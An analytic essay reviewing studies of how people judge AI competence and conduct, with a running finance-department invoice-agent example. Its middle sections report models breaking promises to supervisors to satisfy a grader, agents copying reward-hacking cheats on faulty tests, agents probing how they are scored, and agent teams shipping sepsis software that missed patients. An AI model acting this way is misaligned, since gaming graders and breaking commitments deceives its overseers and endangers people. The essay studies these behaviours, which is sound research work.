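Much of the difference between the slopes for ChatGPT and for people may come from a belief that machines are good at mathematics, rather than a belief that different things are hard for them. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for people was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT. The shallower slope for ChatGPT therefore may not mean that people project only about half as much as they could.

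Participants then saw one result and revised an estimate. Their expectations rose more after a success on a hard question than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy question than on a hard one. The difficulty of the question mattered about twice as much after ChatGPT's successes as after its failures. A manager who sees the invoice agent correctly interpret a complicated building contract could therefore become too confident that it can copy an account number.

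### Sixty problems to delegate

Projection also affects how people divide work between themselves and AI. Someone who sees AI do better than people at one kind of task will conclude that it has more ability and expect it to do better at other kinds too. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that a manager who projects completely will use AI for everything or for nothing, even when splitting the work would be best.

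They tested this by having participants delegate 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or an AI. Half the problems were fairly easy for people, who solved 78% of them, and half were hard for people, who solved 23%. The AI solved 66% of each kind. After each problem, participants saw whether their choice had succeeded, and at the end they chose who would solve ten more problems of each kind. The best choice was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI.

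For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", which had a human-like logo and produced answers as if typing them. The other 58 used a "black box", which the instructions described without any human references. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of problem, compared with 15% in the black-box group. The best choice was made by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black-box group.

These groups were small, and the result was weaker in an earlier run with 309 people, where the black box still reduced over-adoption but did not increase the share of people who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many participants in that run had misjudged which problems were harder for people, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" the second time. The explanation is reasonable, but they came up with it after seeing the first result. The black box also lowered people's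 expectations of the AI in general, though the difference in over-adoption remained after the researchers allowed for that.

Based on the success rates, the best split between people and the AI should produce 14.4 correct answers out of 20. Giving everything to the AI should produce 13.2, and giving everything to people 10.1. Over-adoption therefore loses about one correct answer, and refusing to use the AI loses more than four. A firm that guards only against over-reliance could easily make the larger mistake of refusing to use the AI.

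### Unreasonable answers about car seats

Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to an answer from a library that people have checked, so when it fails, it usually gives good advice about something else. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or recommend a brand of baby food. Neither answer helps, but a person would be more likely to make the first mistake.

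The researchers showed five real conversations with a chatbot to 905 people who had young children or were planning or expecting them. The first three answers were useful and the last two were useless. One group saw useless answers that a reasonable person might have given, while the other saw equally useless answers that were much stranger. Expectations of the chatbot fell 80% more in the group that saw the stranger answers than in the other group, and trust fell 75% more. When offered a link to either the chatbot or a collection of articles, 39% of this group chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% used it, compared with 3.3% of the other group, but these are only about 6 and 15 people.

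Dewey's answers were mostly very useful, so a strange answer was a poor reason to doubt it, though it would be a good reason to doubt a human adviser. Dreyfuss and Raux still decline to call projection a bias, because people who know almost nothing about a system need a starting assumption, and learning about it one task at a time would be slow. This defence is weaker for a finance department, which can test the agent on thousands of old invoices.

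Some newer evidence suggests that projection has less effect on behaviour than on beliefs. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied whether an AI tool made its errors on easy or hard tasks. This changed how well people expected the tool to perform, but did not significantly change how much they relied on it. In an exploratory analysis, the effect appeared mainly among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, so projection may fade as people learn what to expect. The paper gives the example of calculators, which are nothing like people, but everyone knows what they can do and relies on them without hesitation.

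### How uneven performance is now

AI systems have improved greatly since GPT-3.5, but they still do poorly on some easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that should be simple for people, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. At least three out of four people had solved each original.

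The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, the average for these five fell to 85.8%. If each answer had an independent 3% chance of being wrong, a model would get all 16 right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures cluster on particular questions.

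These clusters are hard to see from outside. When one of the 12 best models failed anywhere in a family of four questions, it usually had trouble with only one and answered the other three correctly every time. Different models also tend to fail the same question. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. A finance department that checks its agent with a second supplier's model should therefore not assume that the two will make different mistakes.

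Kelly and colleagues also compared the accuracy of people and models across 19 kinds of question. The correlation was −0.64, meaning that models tended to do worse where people did better. People were worst at logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did worst on tasks such as counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with problems in text.

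The correlation does not mean that tasks are generally easier for machines when they are harder for people. While writing the test, the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the test targets models' weaknesses. They also tested people and models on somewhat different sets of questions. In other work they cite, agents complete long tasks much less reliably than short ones, and longer tasks are presumably harder for people too.

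*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) explains that high average performance is not enough to make a system useful, because users cannot see at first where it is reliable. How much they gain from it depends on whether they can find out. The department might naturally build its acceptance tests for the invoice agent from invoices that had given clerks trouble. It should also include documents that no clerk would get wrong, such as a scanned delivery note with seven boxes ticked.

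The tool view gives the best guidance on competence, mainly because it doesn't start by assuming the agent is like a person. A department that takes this view will test which invoices the agent misreads, since the view itself doesn't predict them. The employee view can work nearly as well if the supervisor judges the agent separately on each type of invoice, but it works badly if the supervisor gives the agent more responsibility for being clever. The persona view helps least, because an agent can play a careful accountant and still miscount boxes.

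### What training teaches a model to aim for

Tests of competence can't show what an agent will try to do, because models with different aims can behave identically during testing. Developers train models partly by having an automated grader score their outputs. One model might learn to do what its developers intend, and another to do whatever the grader rewards. Nobody can tell the two apart as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

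*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This definition applies whether or not the model feels anything about its score.

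The researchers made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed the two. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish a coding task only by breaking the promise. The measure was

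gap = promises broken when the grader rewards finishing − promises broken when the grader rewards honesty

A model that follows its developers should break more promises when leadership wants the task finished, which would make the gap negative. A version from late in the training of OpenAI's o3 model broke its promise 87% of the time after reading documents about a grader that loves results and 9% of the time after reading documents about a grader that loves honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so the ones about results did not teach it to break promises, but the ones about honesty largely stopped it.

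Because promises are a dramatic example, the researchers also tested trivial preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models favoured the grader's preference more strongly as training went on. When the documents described users and leadership disagreeing, with no grader, the results changed much less. This suggests that the models had not simply become more obedient to everyone. But the increase was clear on some tests and uncertain on others, and the researchers don't know why. The tested versions had not been through safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that customers used.

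This result supports the insider view's assumption that a capable model may pursue a goal nobody intended. It also fits the behaviour of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring them. A manager could have guessed something similar from experience of staff who work to their targets. But Højmark and colleagues had a more specific reason to expect it, because almost any system of rewards favours a model that satisfies its grader. The intentional stance describes the resulting behaviour well, but the researchers knew which goal to look for because they knew how developers train models.

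The finding also complicates the employee view of performance targets. Software earns no wage for meeting a target, but Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in everyday use as a kind of grader. If the department tells its invoice agent that it is scored on the number of invoices cleared, a reward-seeking model might clear more of them. Nobody seems to have tested this on invoices. The department could give the agent the same doubtful invoices under instructions that mention a score for speed, a score for accuracy or no score, although the model may recognise such an obvious test and change its behaviour.

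### Cheating that spreads

Agents often work in teams and read each other's output, so one agent's bad conduct may affect the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, mostly using one small OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete.

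When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they could see a shared record of their teammates' work, 94% of those who saw cheating marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where work carried no labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

Vaid considers two explanations. The record may act as permission because it shows what the group tolerates. People, too, tend to break a rule more readily after seeing others get away with it. Or the record may supply a method, since every honest solution had failed and the record contained code that worked.

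The strongest evidence for permission comes from experiments that kept the cheat the same and changed what the agents read about it. A note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat's author cut copying from 96% to 68%. A single sentence explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 agents to cheat with no example to copy, against 4 of 68 without it. (That sentence also fits reward-seeking, since it tells the agent what the grader wants.)

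However, 68% is a high rate of copying after a penalty. If a clerk were disciplined for a false expense claim, a manager would not expect two-thirds of the office to submit one. Similarly, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. A message from the cheater recommending the method made almost no difference, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with it and 54 of 84 without it. If agents cared what their teammates thought, the message would probably have had more effect. These results favour the view that agents were learning a method.

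The persona view predicts agents' behaviour only moderately well. On this view, an agent whose conversation already contains cheating should continue in character. Of agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the notes, the rate was 39%. But an agent's own earlier cheating should also be the best evidence of its character, and agents copied a cheat slightly less often when the record presented it as their own previous attempt (72 of 84) than as a teammate's (84 of 84).

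None of these explanations predicts which model will misbehave. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another team found the reverse order among slightly older models, where Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. A firm should test the model it is buying, in the arrangement it plans to use.

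In the same experiment, an honest agent's warning held cheating to 20% when the record had not labelled the cheat, but 82% of agents still cheated when the record had already accepted it. If several invoice agents learn from a shared file of approved memos, one bad memo could affect all of them. The department should check memos before adding them to the file, and probably delete rejected ones instead of leaving them there with a label, though Vaid did not test deletion.

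### When safety is nobody's task

An agent team can also behave badly without anyone breaking a rule. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between them. Either one agent did all the work, or a manager agent divided it among eight others.

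The teams tended to favour saving money. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' software was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A firm therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make a safer team, or that a team safe on one task will be safe on another.

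Srinivasan and colleagues explain the gap by diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term for a bystander's tendency to do less in an emergency when others are present. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, and so less likely to discover that it was missing sick patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. After the researchers accounted for testing, discovery and attempted repairs, the difference between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4. On the news task, these behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model, so the evidence for this explanation is much weaker there.

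The researchers tried group chats, several forms of peer review and safety-focused reviews, but none worked reliably. The most reliable arrangement combined a written safety specification with a "safety lead", an agent responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any part of it. The specification seems to have worked differently from the lead. It made agents more cautious but did not get them to test more.

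Srinivasan and colleagues acknowledge a less human explanation. Developers train models to follow instructions closely, and each agent had instructions to build one part, so an agent that builds its part and stops may be doing as it was told. One of the failed remedies counts somewhat against this. The researchers told every agent that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system and should fix any problem it saw. If narrow instructions were the entire cause, these broader ones should have closed the gap on the sepsis task, but they did not. A manager who knew about the bystander effect would also advise against giving everyone the same responsibility.

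A better test would give a single agent one part of the work and tell it that the other parts came from ordinary software. If it ignored the patients as often as a team member did, the narrow task would explain the result. If it checked more often than a team member did, the presence of other agents would have an effect of its own. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with other companies' models, since they used only Claude.

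If a finance department split invoice work between agents that read, match and write memos, it would be sensible to make one of them responsible for whether the final recommendation is right. On the insider view, that agent should not have the power to change everything, which the researchers' safety lead had. The department might therefore let it hold any payment but keep the existing limits on what it can edit or release.

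### Similar patterns and similar causes

AI agents in these experiments often behaved like people. They focused on what was being measured, copied rule-breaking that others had got away with, and neglected problems outside their own tasks. A manager with no technical knowledge could have predicted the direction of all three results.

This resemblance does not show that agents and people copy for the same reasons. Someone who copies a colleague's shortcut may want approval or fear looking foolish, but Vaid's results can be explained without either motive. A model trained on human writing could reproduce a human pattern without whatever causes it in people. The cause matters when a firm chooses a remedy. If agents copied cheats to fit in, a penalty or a disapproving colleague should discourage them, but if they copy because they can see the method, the firm should remove it.

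Human analogy also predicted the size of the effects poorly, though it is a good source of ideas about what might go wrong. It gives no reason to expect the same model to show a gap of 59 points on one task and 3 on another, or one company's model to copy nearly every cheat and another's to copy none.

### Testing the hypothesis

On this evidence, human analogies seem to mislead people more about AI systems' competence than about their conduct. People used human difficulty to predict GPT-3.5's mistakes, but the two were unrelated. On the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, the opposite prediction would often have been more accurate. Comparisons with human conduct at least led to predictions in the right direction.

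But the way researchers chose their experiments favours this conclusion. Kelly and colleagues looked for simple questions that models fail, so human difficulty was bound to be a bad guide to how models did on them. Vaid and Srinivasan and colleagues took their hypotheses from research on people, so they were likely to find humanlike conduct if it existed. Nobody looked as hard for tasks where human difficulty predicts AI performance well, or for conduct that no person would recognise. The hypothesis is plausible, but these studies can't establish it.

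A fair test would draw ordinary tasks and ordinary temptations from the same workplaces, and measure people and AI agents on both. Forecasters would then predict the agents' results, half of them after seeing how people had done and half without that information. The value of the human comparison would be

improvement = 1 − (forecast error with human results ÷ forecast error without them)

An improvement of zero would mean that the human results did not help, and a negative figure would mean that they made the forecasts worse. The hypothesis would be wrong if the improvement were as large for competence as for conduct. It would also be weakened if the improvement for conduct disappeared whenever the researchers switched to another supplier's model, and Vaid's results suggest that this is a real possibility.

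A finance department could try this on a small scale by giving 200 old invoices to three clerks and to the agent, then checking whether they get the same ones wrong. To compare conduct, it could add a few invoices that nobody can match honestly, along with an easy way to fake a match, and count how often the clerks and the agent fake one.

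## Whether calling AI an employee weakens people's checking

A manager who thinks of the invoice agent as an employee may check its work differently, regardless of how well it performs. Wiles and colleagues call their example agent Heath Ledger, and a manager might read a memo from Heath Ledger in accounts payable more quickly than the same memo from a piece of software. The researchers tested this idea in an experiment with 813 managers. Across the whole sample, attributing the work to an AI employee instead of an AI tool did not significantly change any of the main outcomes. The results that made the news come from a much smaller group, the managers whose firms already list AI agents on organisation or workflow charts.

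### Five documents and three authors

About a week after the survey of 1,261 HR and finance managers, 857 of them completed the experiment, and the researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check. Each manager had 20 minutes to review as many as they could of five documents with planted errors. Finance managers got budget documents and HR managers got job descriptions.

Managers in the same field all reviewed the same documents, and only the introduction varied. Of these managers, 261 were told that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another 274 were told that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them, and 278 that the drafts came from Alex, a human employee who reported to them.

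The measure of accuracy was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that were real errors) with recall (the share of the errors that the manager flagged):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, of which 8 are real errors. Precision is then 0.67, recall is 0.40 and F1 is 0.50. A manager can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only one obvious mistake.

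The researchers also asked whether managers wanted somebody else to review the documents. Almost everyone said yes when the request had no consequences, so the researchers asked again with a possible reward and penalty. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half the errors, and lost three if they had caught more than half. Finally, managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, their organisation's leadership and the AI system.

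### What changed, and for whom

The table compares the AI employee group with the AI tool group, first for all managers and then for those at firms with agents on their charts ("chart firms").

| Outcome | All managers: AI tool | Change for AI employee | Chart firms: AI tool | Change for AI employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | 0.48 | −0.003 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors found (recall) | 0.41 | −0.003 | 0.37 | −0.07 |
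| Requested a review, with tickets at stake | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Accountability assigned to oneself | 59% | −1 point | 51% | −9 points |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

The 95% confidence interval for the label's overall effect on accuracy runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 3, so the label is unlikely to have made managers in general much worse at finding errors. The strongest evidence of an overall effect was a three-point increase in accountability for the AI, which is significant only at the lenient 10% level.

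At firms that list AI agents on their organisation charts, managers who thought they were checking ALEX-3's work did worse, asked for help more often and took less responsibility. Wiles and colleagues expected the label to matter more at these firms, because an "AI employee" is a real category there and may sound like empty talk elsewhere. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles compares the effect to naming a spreadsheet Steve. People who find a mistake in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if the spreadsheet were called Steve, they might eventually blame Steve.

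Managers in every group missed more than half of the errors. Time pressure may explain much of this, since they had four minutes per document. But a finance department that relies on a manager's review as its main safeguard should worry more about the 59% of errors that the tool group missed than about whether the AI is called an employee.

### Whether the extra reviews were buck-passing

Kropp told Rogelberg that the extra requests for review amounted to "people sort of passing the buck". The results only partly support this explanation. On average, chart-firm managers in the tool group found 37% of the errors, and the AI employee group found about 30%. Under the ticket rules, a manager who had found fewer than half was right to ask for another reviewer.

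Wiles and colleagues measured how often managers made the right decision by this standard. At chart firms, the tool group did so about half the time, and the AI employee group's rate was about 17 percentage points higher. The AI employee group checked less well but asked for help more often when the documents needed it. If the second reviewer is careful, the firm might catch as many errors as before, though the extra review would take a colleague's time.

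The second review could also fail, because a reviewer who assumes that the manager has read the file properly may skim it too. The experiment did not test this, since nobody in it carried out the second review. The finance department could guard against skimming by having the manager record which documents they opened before passing an invoice on.

### How the subgroup disappeared from the news

BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, a summary of a Harvard Business Review article by members of the research team, reports that a study of more than 1,200 managers found that they identified 18% fewer errors when they thought an AI employee had done the work. BCG's *How AI "Employees" Reshape Workplace Behavior* (2026) repeats the figure. Neither summary mentions that the effect appeared only at chart firms. The 1,200 managers are those who took the survey, and the experiment's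 results cover only about two-thirds of them.

The March 2026 draft by Wiles and colleagues gives a 16% fall in F1, from 0.44. Recall, which better measures how many errors people found, fell by about 19%, from 0.37. The press figure of 18% is therefore reasonable for the chart firms, but the corresponding fall for all managers is less than 1%.

Other coverage was more careful. *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026), which The Star reprinted from The New York Times, reports that the stated source of the documents generally made little difference, and then describes the exception. HCAMag also reports both, citing the paper's July 2026 version, which has a new subtitle but still gives 16%.

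### How firm the subgroup result is

The subgroup is small. If 23% of the managers in the experiment came from chart firms, as in the survey, there were about 187 of them, or 62 in each group. The accuracy results include only 713 of the 813 managers, which leaves about 55 from chart firms per group. By a rough calculation, a direct comparison of two groups that size would need a difference of at least 11 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. When studies this small find a significant effect, they tend to overestimate it, because smaller estimates would not have reached significance.

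It is also unclear whether the researchers planned to compare firms with and without agents on their charts. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), the trial's registry entry, dates from 6 January 2026, three days before the experiment began. (The March draft puts the experiment in January 2025, which looks like a slip.) The public part of the entry lists the three groups and the main outcomes but not this comparison, and the full analysis plan is not public. The researchers asked about charts in the survey before any manager had read about ALEX-3, so the label cannot have influenced the answers. However, they balanced the three groups only on managers' use of AI, not on their answers about charts.

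The researchers' charts show 90% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95%. The more important test is whether the label had a different effect at chart firms than elsewhere:

| Outcome | Difference between chart firms and others in the label's effect | 95% interval (calculated from the standard errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (F1) | −8 points | −16 to −1 |
| Requested a review, with tickets at stake | +25 points | +8 to +42 |
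| Accountability assigned to oneself | −10 points | −20 to +0.4 |
| Accountability assigned to the AI | +7 points | −1 to +14 |

Both intervals for accountability include zero. The result for accuracy would not remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing several outcomes at once, but the result for requesting a review probably would. The experiment therefore gives better evidence that the label makes some managers request a review than that it makes them careless.

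The estimates may also be somewhat too large. To gain precision, the researchers assumed that working at a chart firm shifts the results equally for managers who reviewed a tool's work and those who reviewed a person's. This assumption cannot hold for the accountability assigned to the AI. In the tool group, chart-firm managers assigned it 19%, compared with 12% at other firms, while in the human group the figure was zero because there was no AI to hold accountable. Averaging the two groups therefore underestimates how much accountability chart-firm managers already assign to a tool, and so overstates the rise for an AI employee. Comparing the AI employee group directly with the tool group would probably give a rise of 5 or 6 points instead of 8, and a fall in accuracy of about 5 points instead of 7. The rise in requests for review would hardly change.

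Firms chose for themselves whether to put agents on their charts, a problem that a larger sample would not solve. The researchers assigned the label at random within chart firms, so they can attribute a difference there to what managers read, but they cannot conclude that the charts made those managers susceptible. Chart firms were larger, with 31% employing more than 10,000 people, compared with 17% of other firms. Their respondents were also more junior, with 43% being managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30% elsewhere.

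Wiles and colleagues checked whether firm size, the technology industry or daily use of AI produced the same pattern, and none did. They do not report the same check for seniority, although junior managers might well be quicker to ask for a second opinion. Respondents at firms with AI on the organisation chart were also twice as likely to report that their organisation discourages people from using AI (18% against 9%). This is odd for such firms, and a few respondents may have tended to answer "yes" regardless of the question.

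### A new tool and a colleague of six months

The introductions differed in more than the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had used the tool themselves and had started only recently. Managers in the AI employee group read that ALEX-3 had written the drafts, had joined their team six months earlier and appeared on the department's organisation chart. Most people would check new software more closely than software their department had used for six months, whatever it was called. They might also feel more responsible for a draft they had produced themselves.

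The human employee group helps with this problem because Alex had also been on the team for six months, reported to the manager and appeared on the chart. At chart firms, managers reviewing Alex's work were about 5 points more accurate than the tool group and requested 14 points fewer reviews. So having an established subordinate write the drafts doesn't seem to be enough to weaken checking.

But six months may mean something different for software than for a person, because a manager might assume that the IT department had fixed any serious faults in ALEX-3 by then. According to HCAMag, Wiles thinks managers tend to assume their organisation would not have given them a bad AI employee. The researchers also described Alex as a recent hire from another company, which is a reason to check a person's work carefully. Comparing ALEX-3 with the human group therefore can't show which part of ALEX-3's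 description made the difference.

The researchers also reran their analysis with the human group as the baseline, and concluded that managers don't oversee AI employees the same way they oversee people. This analysis should not count as a second confirmation, because it uses the same equation in a different form and gives identical estimates of how the label's effect differs at chart firms.

A fourth group would have better shown whether the job title weakened checking. Its managers would have read that an AI tool their team had used for six months had written the drafts without their involvement. If they had checked as poorly as the ALEX-3 group, the job title would not be the cause. This matters to the finance department because its invoice agent will also become familiar after six months, even if everyone calls it software.

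### Whether the label helps firms adopt AI

According to Kropp and colleagues, some leaders call AI an employee to make it seem less foreign to staff, or to show investors and customers that the firm is ambitious about AI. If the label made staff much keener to use AI, a firm might reasonably accept somewhat less careful checking.

The experiment found no such benefit. In the tool group, 89% of managers wanted to adopt AI tools for their work. The share was about 2 points lower in the AI employee group, a difference well within chance. The groups also did not differ significantly in their excitement about AI or their willingness to spend time learning to use it. But so many managers were already in favour that the label could not have increased support much, so a sceptical workforce would be a better test.

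The label also had little effect on how much power managers would give the AI. In the tool group, 42% recommended letting the assistant make at least some decisions without human intervention. The figure was 6 points higher for the AI employee, which is not significant, and 23 points higher for the human employee. But managers who read about ALEX-3 were 11 points more likely to say they would be comfortable managing an AI employee. This gives the familiarity argument some support, although their answers may reflect the 20 minutes they had just spent pretending to manage one.

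Rogelberg reports that the label also raised concern about being replaced by AI by 7% and lowered trust in how the workplace would deploy it by 10%. Rogelberg attributes these figures to the group that reviewed an AI employee's work, but in the March draft the label had no significant effect on worries about job security. The figures more likely come from the survey, in which managers whose leaders described AI as a teammate were more worried about their jobs and less trusting, but also keener to adopt AI. Because leaders chose their own words, the survey can't show that the words caused any of these attitudes. However, Krass reports that one manager told the researchers that putting AI on the organisation chart is a good way to make people feel replaceable.

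Fuller, by contrast, advises firms to treat agents more like employees to improve adoption. The two positions are compatible, because Fuller is recommending defined roles, clear limits and regular evaluation. The experiment tested how a one-paragraph description affected what people said they would do, so it is evidence only about the label. The finance department could give its agent a login, a probation period and a named supervisor without giving it a name or a place on the organisation chart.

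### Crediting AI with intelligence or with feeling

A job title might weaken checking by making an AI agent seem cleverer or more like a person with feelings. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) examined whether either belief is associated with taking an AI system's advice in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. They asked 410 US adults to rate ChatGPT on ten mental capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and memory, and ten related to experience, such as happiness and fear. These groups correspond roughly to the two dimensions of mind perception. They also asked separately whether ChatGPT had conscious experiences.

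Participants also answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw one attributed to ChatGPT and could change their own. The advice actually came from people who had answered the same questions earlier, and it was right 62% of the time, about as often as the participants were. When it differed from their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time, and their accuracy did not improve.

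People who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence switched more often. The estimates imply that, among people who thought it had almost no feelings, those who rated its intelligence 25 points higher on the 100-point scale switched about 8 percentage points more often. People who credited it with more experience switched slightly less often. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that an emotional adviser may seem more volatile or biased on a factual question. The pattern might reverse on personal matters.

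The correlation between seeing ChatGPT as conscious and switching was slightly negative (−0.10). There was strong evidence against a positive relationship, but not enough to tell a weak negative one from none. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (a correlation of 0.25), but they did not follow it more. A firm that surveys its managers about trust in the invoice agent could easily misjudge what they do with its memos.

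These are correlations, so they can't show that making an AI system seem cleverer would cause people to follow its advice. People who rarely check anything might also be generous in their ratings. Following a tip about populations is quite different from approving a budget. But the study suggests that a firm worried about over-reliance should pay more attention to claims about how clever its agent is than to whether staff think it has feelings.

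The results at chart firms fit better with the explanation Wiles gave HCAMag, that managers saw the checking as "already not my job", than with the idea that managers had more faith in ALEX-3's intelligence. Managers who trusted its work more should have asked for fewer second reviews and felt more confident signing off the documents. Instead, they asked for more reviews, and their confidence did not rise. Wiles and colleagues did not ask managers what mental capacities they thought ALEX-3 had, so neither explanation has been tested directly.

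In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed 470 US adults either no video or a short video that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video led people to attribute more mental capacities to the models, but the other two videos did not lower these beliefs. In a second study with 604 people, the machine video made participants less likely to rely on answers that contradicted themselves. The machine video therefore changed behaviour without a matching change in beliefs about minds. It also explained how the models generate text, so the explanation may have mattered more than the word "machine".

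### What a finance department could test

The department could run its own version of the experiment. It would plant errors in the approval memos, label half of them "prepared by the invoice system" and the rest "prepared by Heath Ledger, accounts payable", and count how many errors the managers caught under each label. Everything else about the agent would stay the same, so the result would not be confounded by other differences, as it would be in a comparison between a new tool and a colleague of six months.

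But the test would need a lot of memos. If managers normally catch 40% of planted errors and the name lowers this to 33%, the department would need roughly 740 planted errors under each heading to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few departments would plant 1,480 errors in their own accounts. Wiles and colleagues found no sign in their experiment that the name makes people keener to use AI, so it would be easier to leave it off the memos and spend the time finding out why managers miss so many errors under any heading.

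## Whether understanding the system makes people better overseers

Managers might miss an AI agent's errors because they don't understand how it works. Safety engineers have long taken this view of aircraft, medical devices and cars. An operator with an accurate mental model of a machine should notice sooner when it is going wrong and know what to do about it. If the same is true of AI agents, a firm could improve its checking by teaching managers how the agents work.

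### Drivers who knew what cruise control would miss

Adaptive cruise control slows a car to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead, but it doesn't respond to everything on the road. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *The Impact of Driver's Mental Models of Advanced Vehicle Technologies* (2020) tested 78 experienced drivers in a simulator. All learned how to switch the system on and adjust it. Half also learned what it could and could not do in various situations. This group scored 93% on a knowledge test, and the other group scored 66%.

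In three situations, including one with a slow motorcycle ahead, the cruise control failed to respond. Among the drivers who switched it off, the better-informed ones did so sooner and stayed further from the obstacle. The less-informed drivers had more collisions, though there were few overall. The better-informed drivers were also more likely to switch the system off when it had correctly begun to slow for a vehicle, so they may also have become more cautious in general.

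The experiment probably overstates the lesson's effect. The researchers assigned drivers to the two groups by their answers to a screening questionnaire, not at random, so the better-informed group may have known more to begin with. A later study by the foundation, which AAA (2023) announced, varied how many rare failures drivers experienced while using the system. According to ITS Digest's *Exposure to Edge-Cases Helps Drivers Use ADAS*, drivers who experienced some failures understood the system better than those who experienced only routine traffic.

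### Cover letters with planted errors

Rismani and colleagues expected understanding to help with an AI writing assistant too. They gave 48 people with little experience of such tools up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. Whenever a participant pressed Tab, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue. The researchers had planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

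Before writing, half the participants watched a video on how to use the assistant, which should give them a functional model. The other half watched a video that also explained how a language model produces the suggestions, how the system filters them and how the text already on the page affects them. This should give that group a structural model.

The structural group learned more about the system, averaging 6.1 correct answers to seven questions, compared with 5.2 for the functional group. They also rated the assistant easier to use, at 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.9 (*t*(46) = −2.07, *p* = .022). This difference was not significant at the stricter .01 threshold the researchers used because they were testing five related ratings.

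But the structural group's letters had more errors per word (*t*(46) = −2.316, *d* = 0.67). The researchers report a one-sided test, which is odd because they had predicted the opposite result. A two-sided test would give a *p*-value of about .025, which is still statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be from 0.1 to 1.25 standard deviations.

The two groups used the assistant in much the same way (first five rows of the table), but they differed in how many faulty suggestions they accepted.

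| Measure | Functional group | Structural group | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for suggestions per 100 words | 7.1 | 7.4 | .41 |
| Suggestions accepted, as a share of requests | 65% | 69% | .25 |
| Text deleted soon after accepting it | 17% | 18% | .87 |
| Instructions to the assistant per 100 words | 2.8 | 2.4 | .73 |
| Share of the letter that participants typed themselves | 61% | 58% | .31 |
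| Share of accepted suggestions with a planted error | 15% | 23% | .084 |
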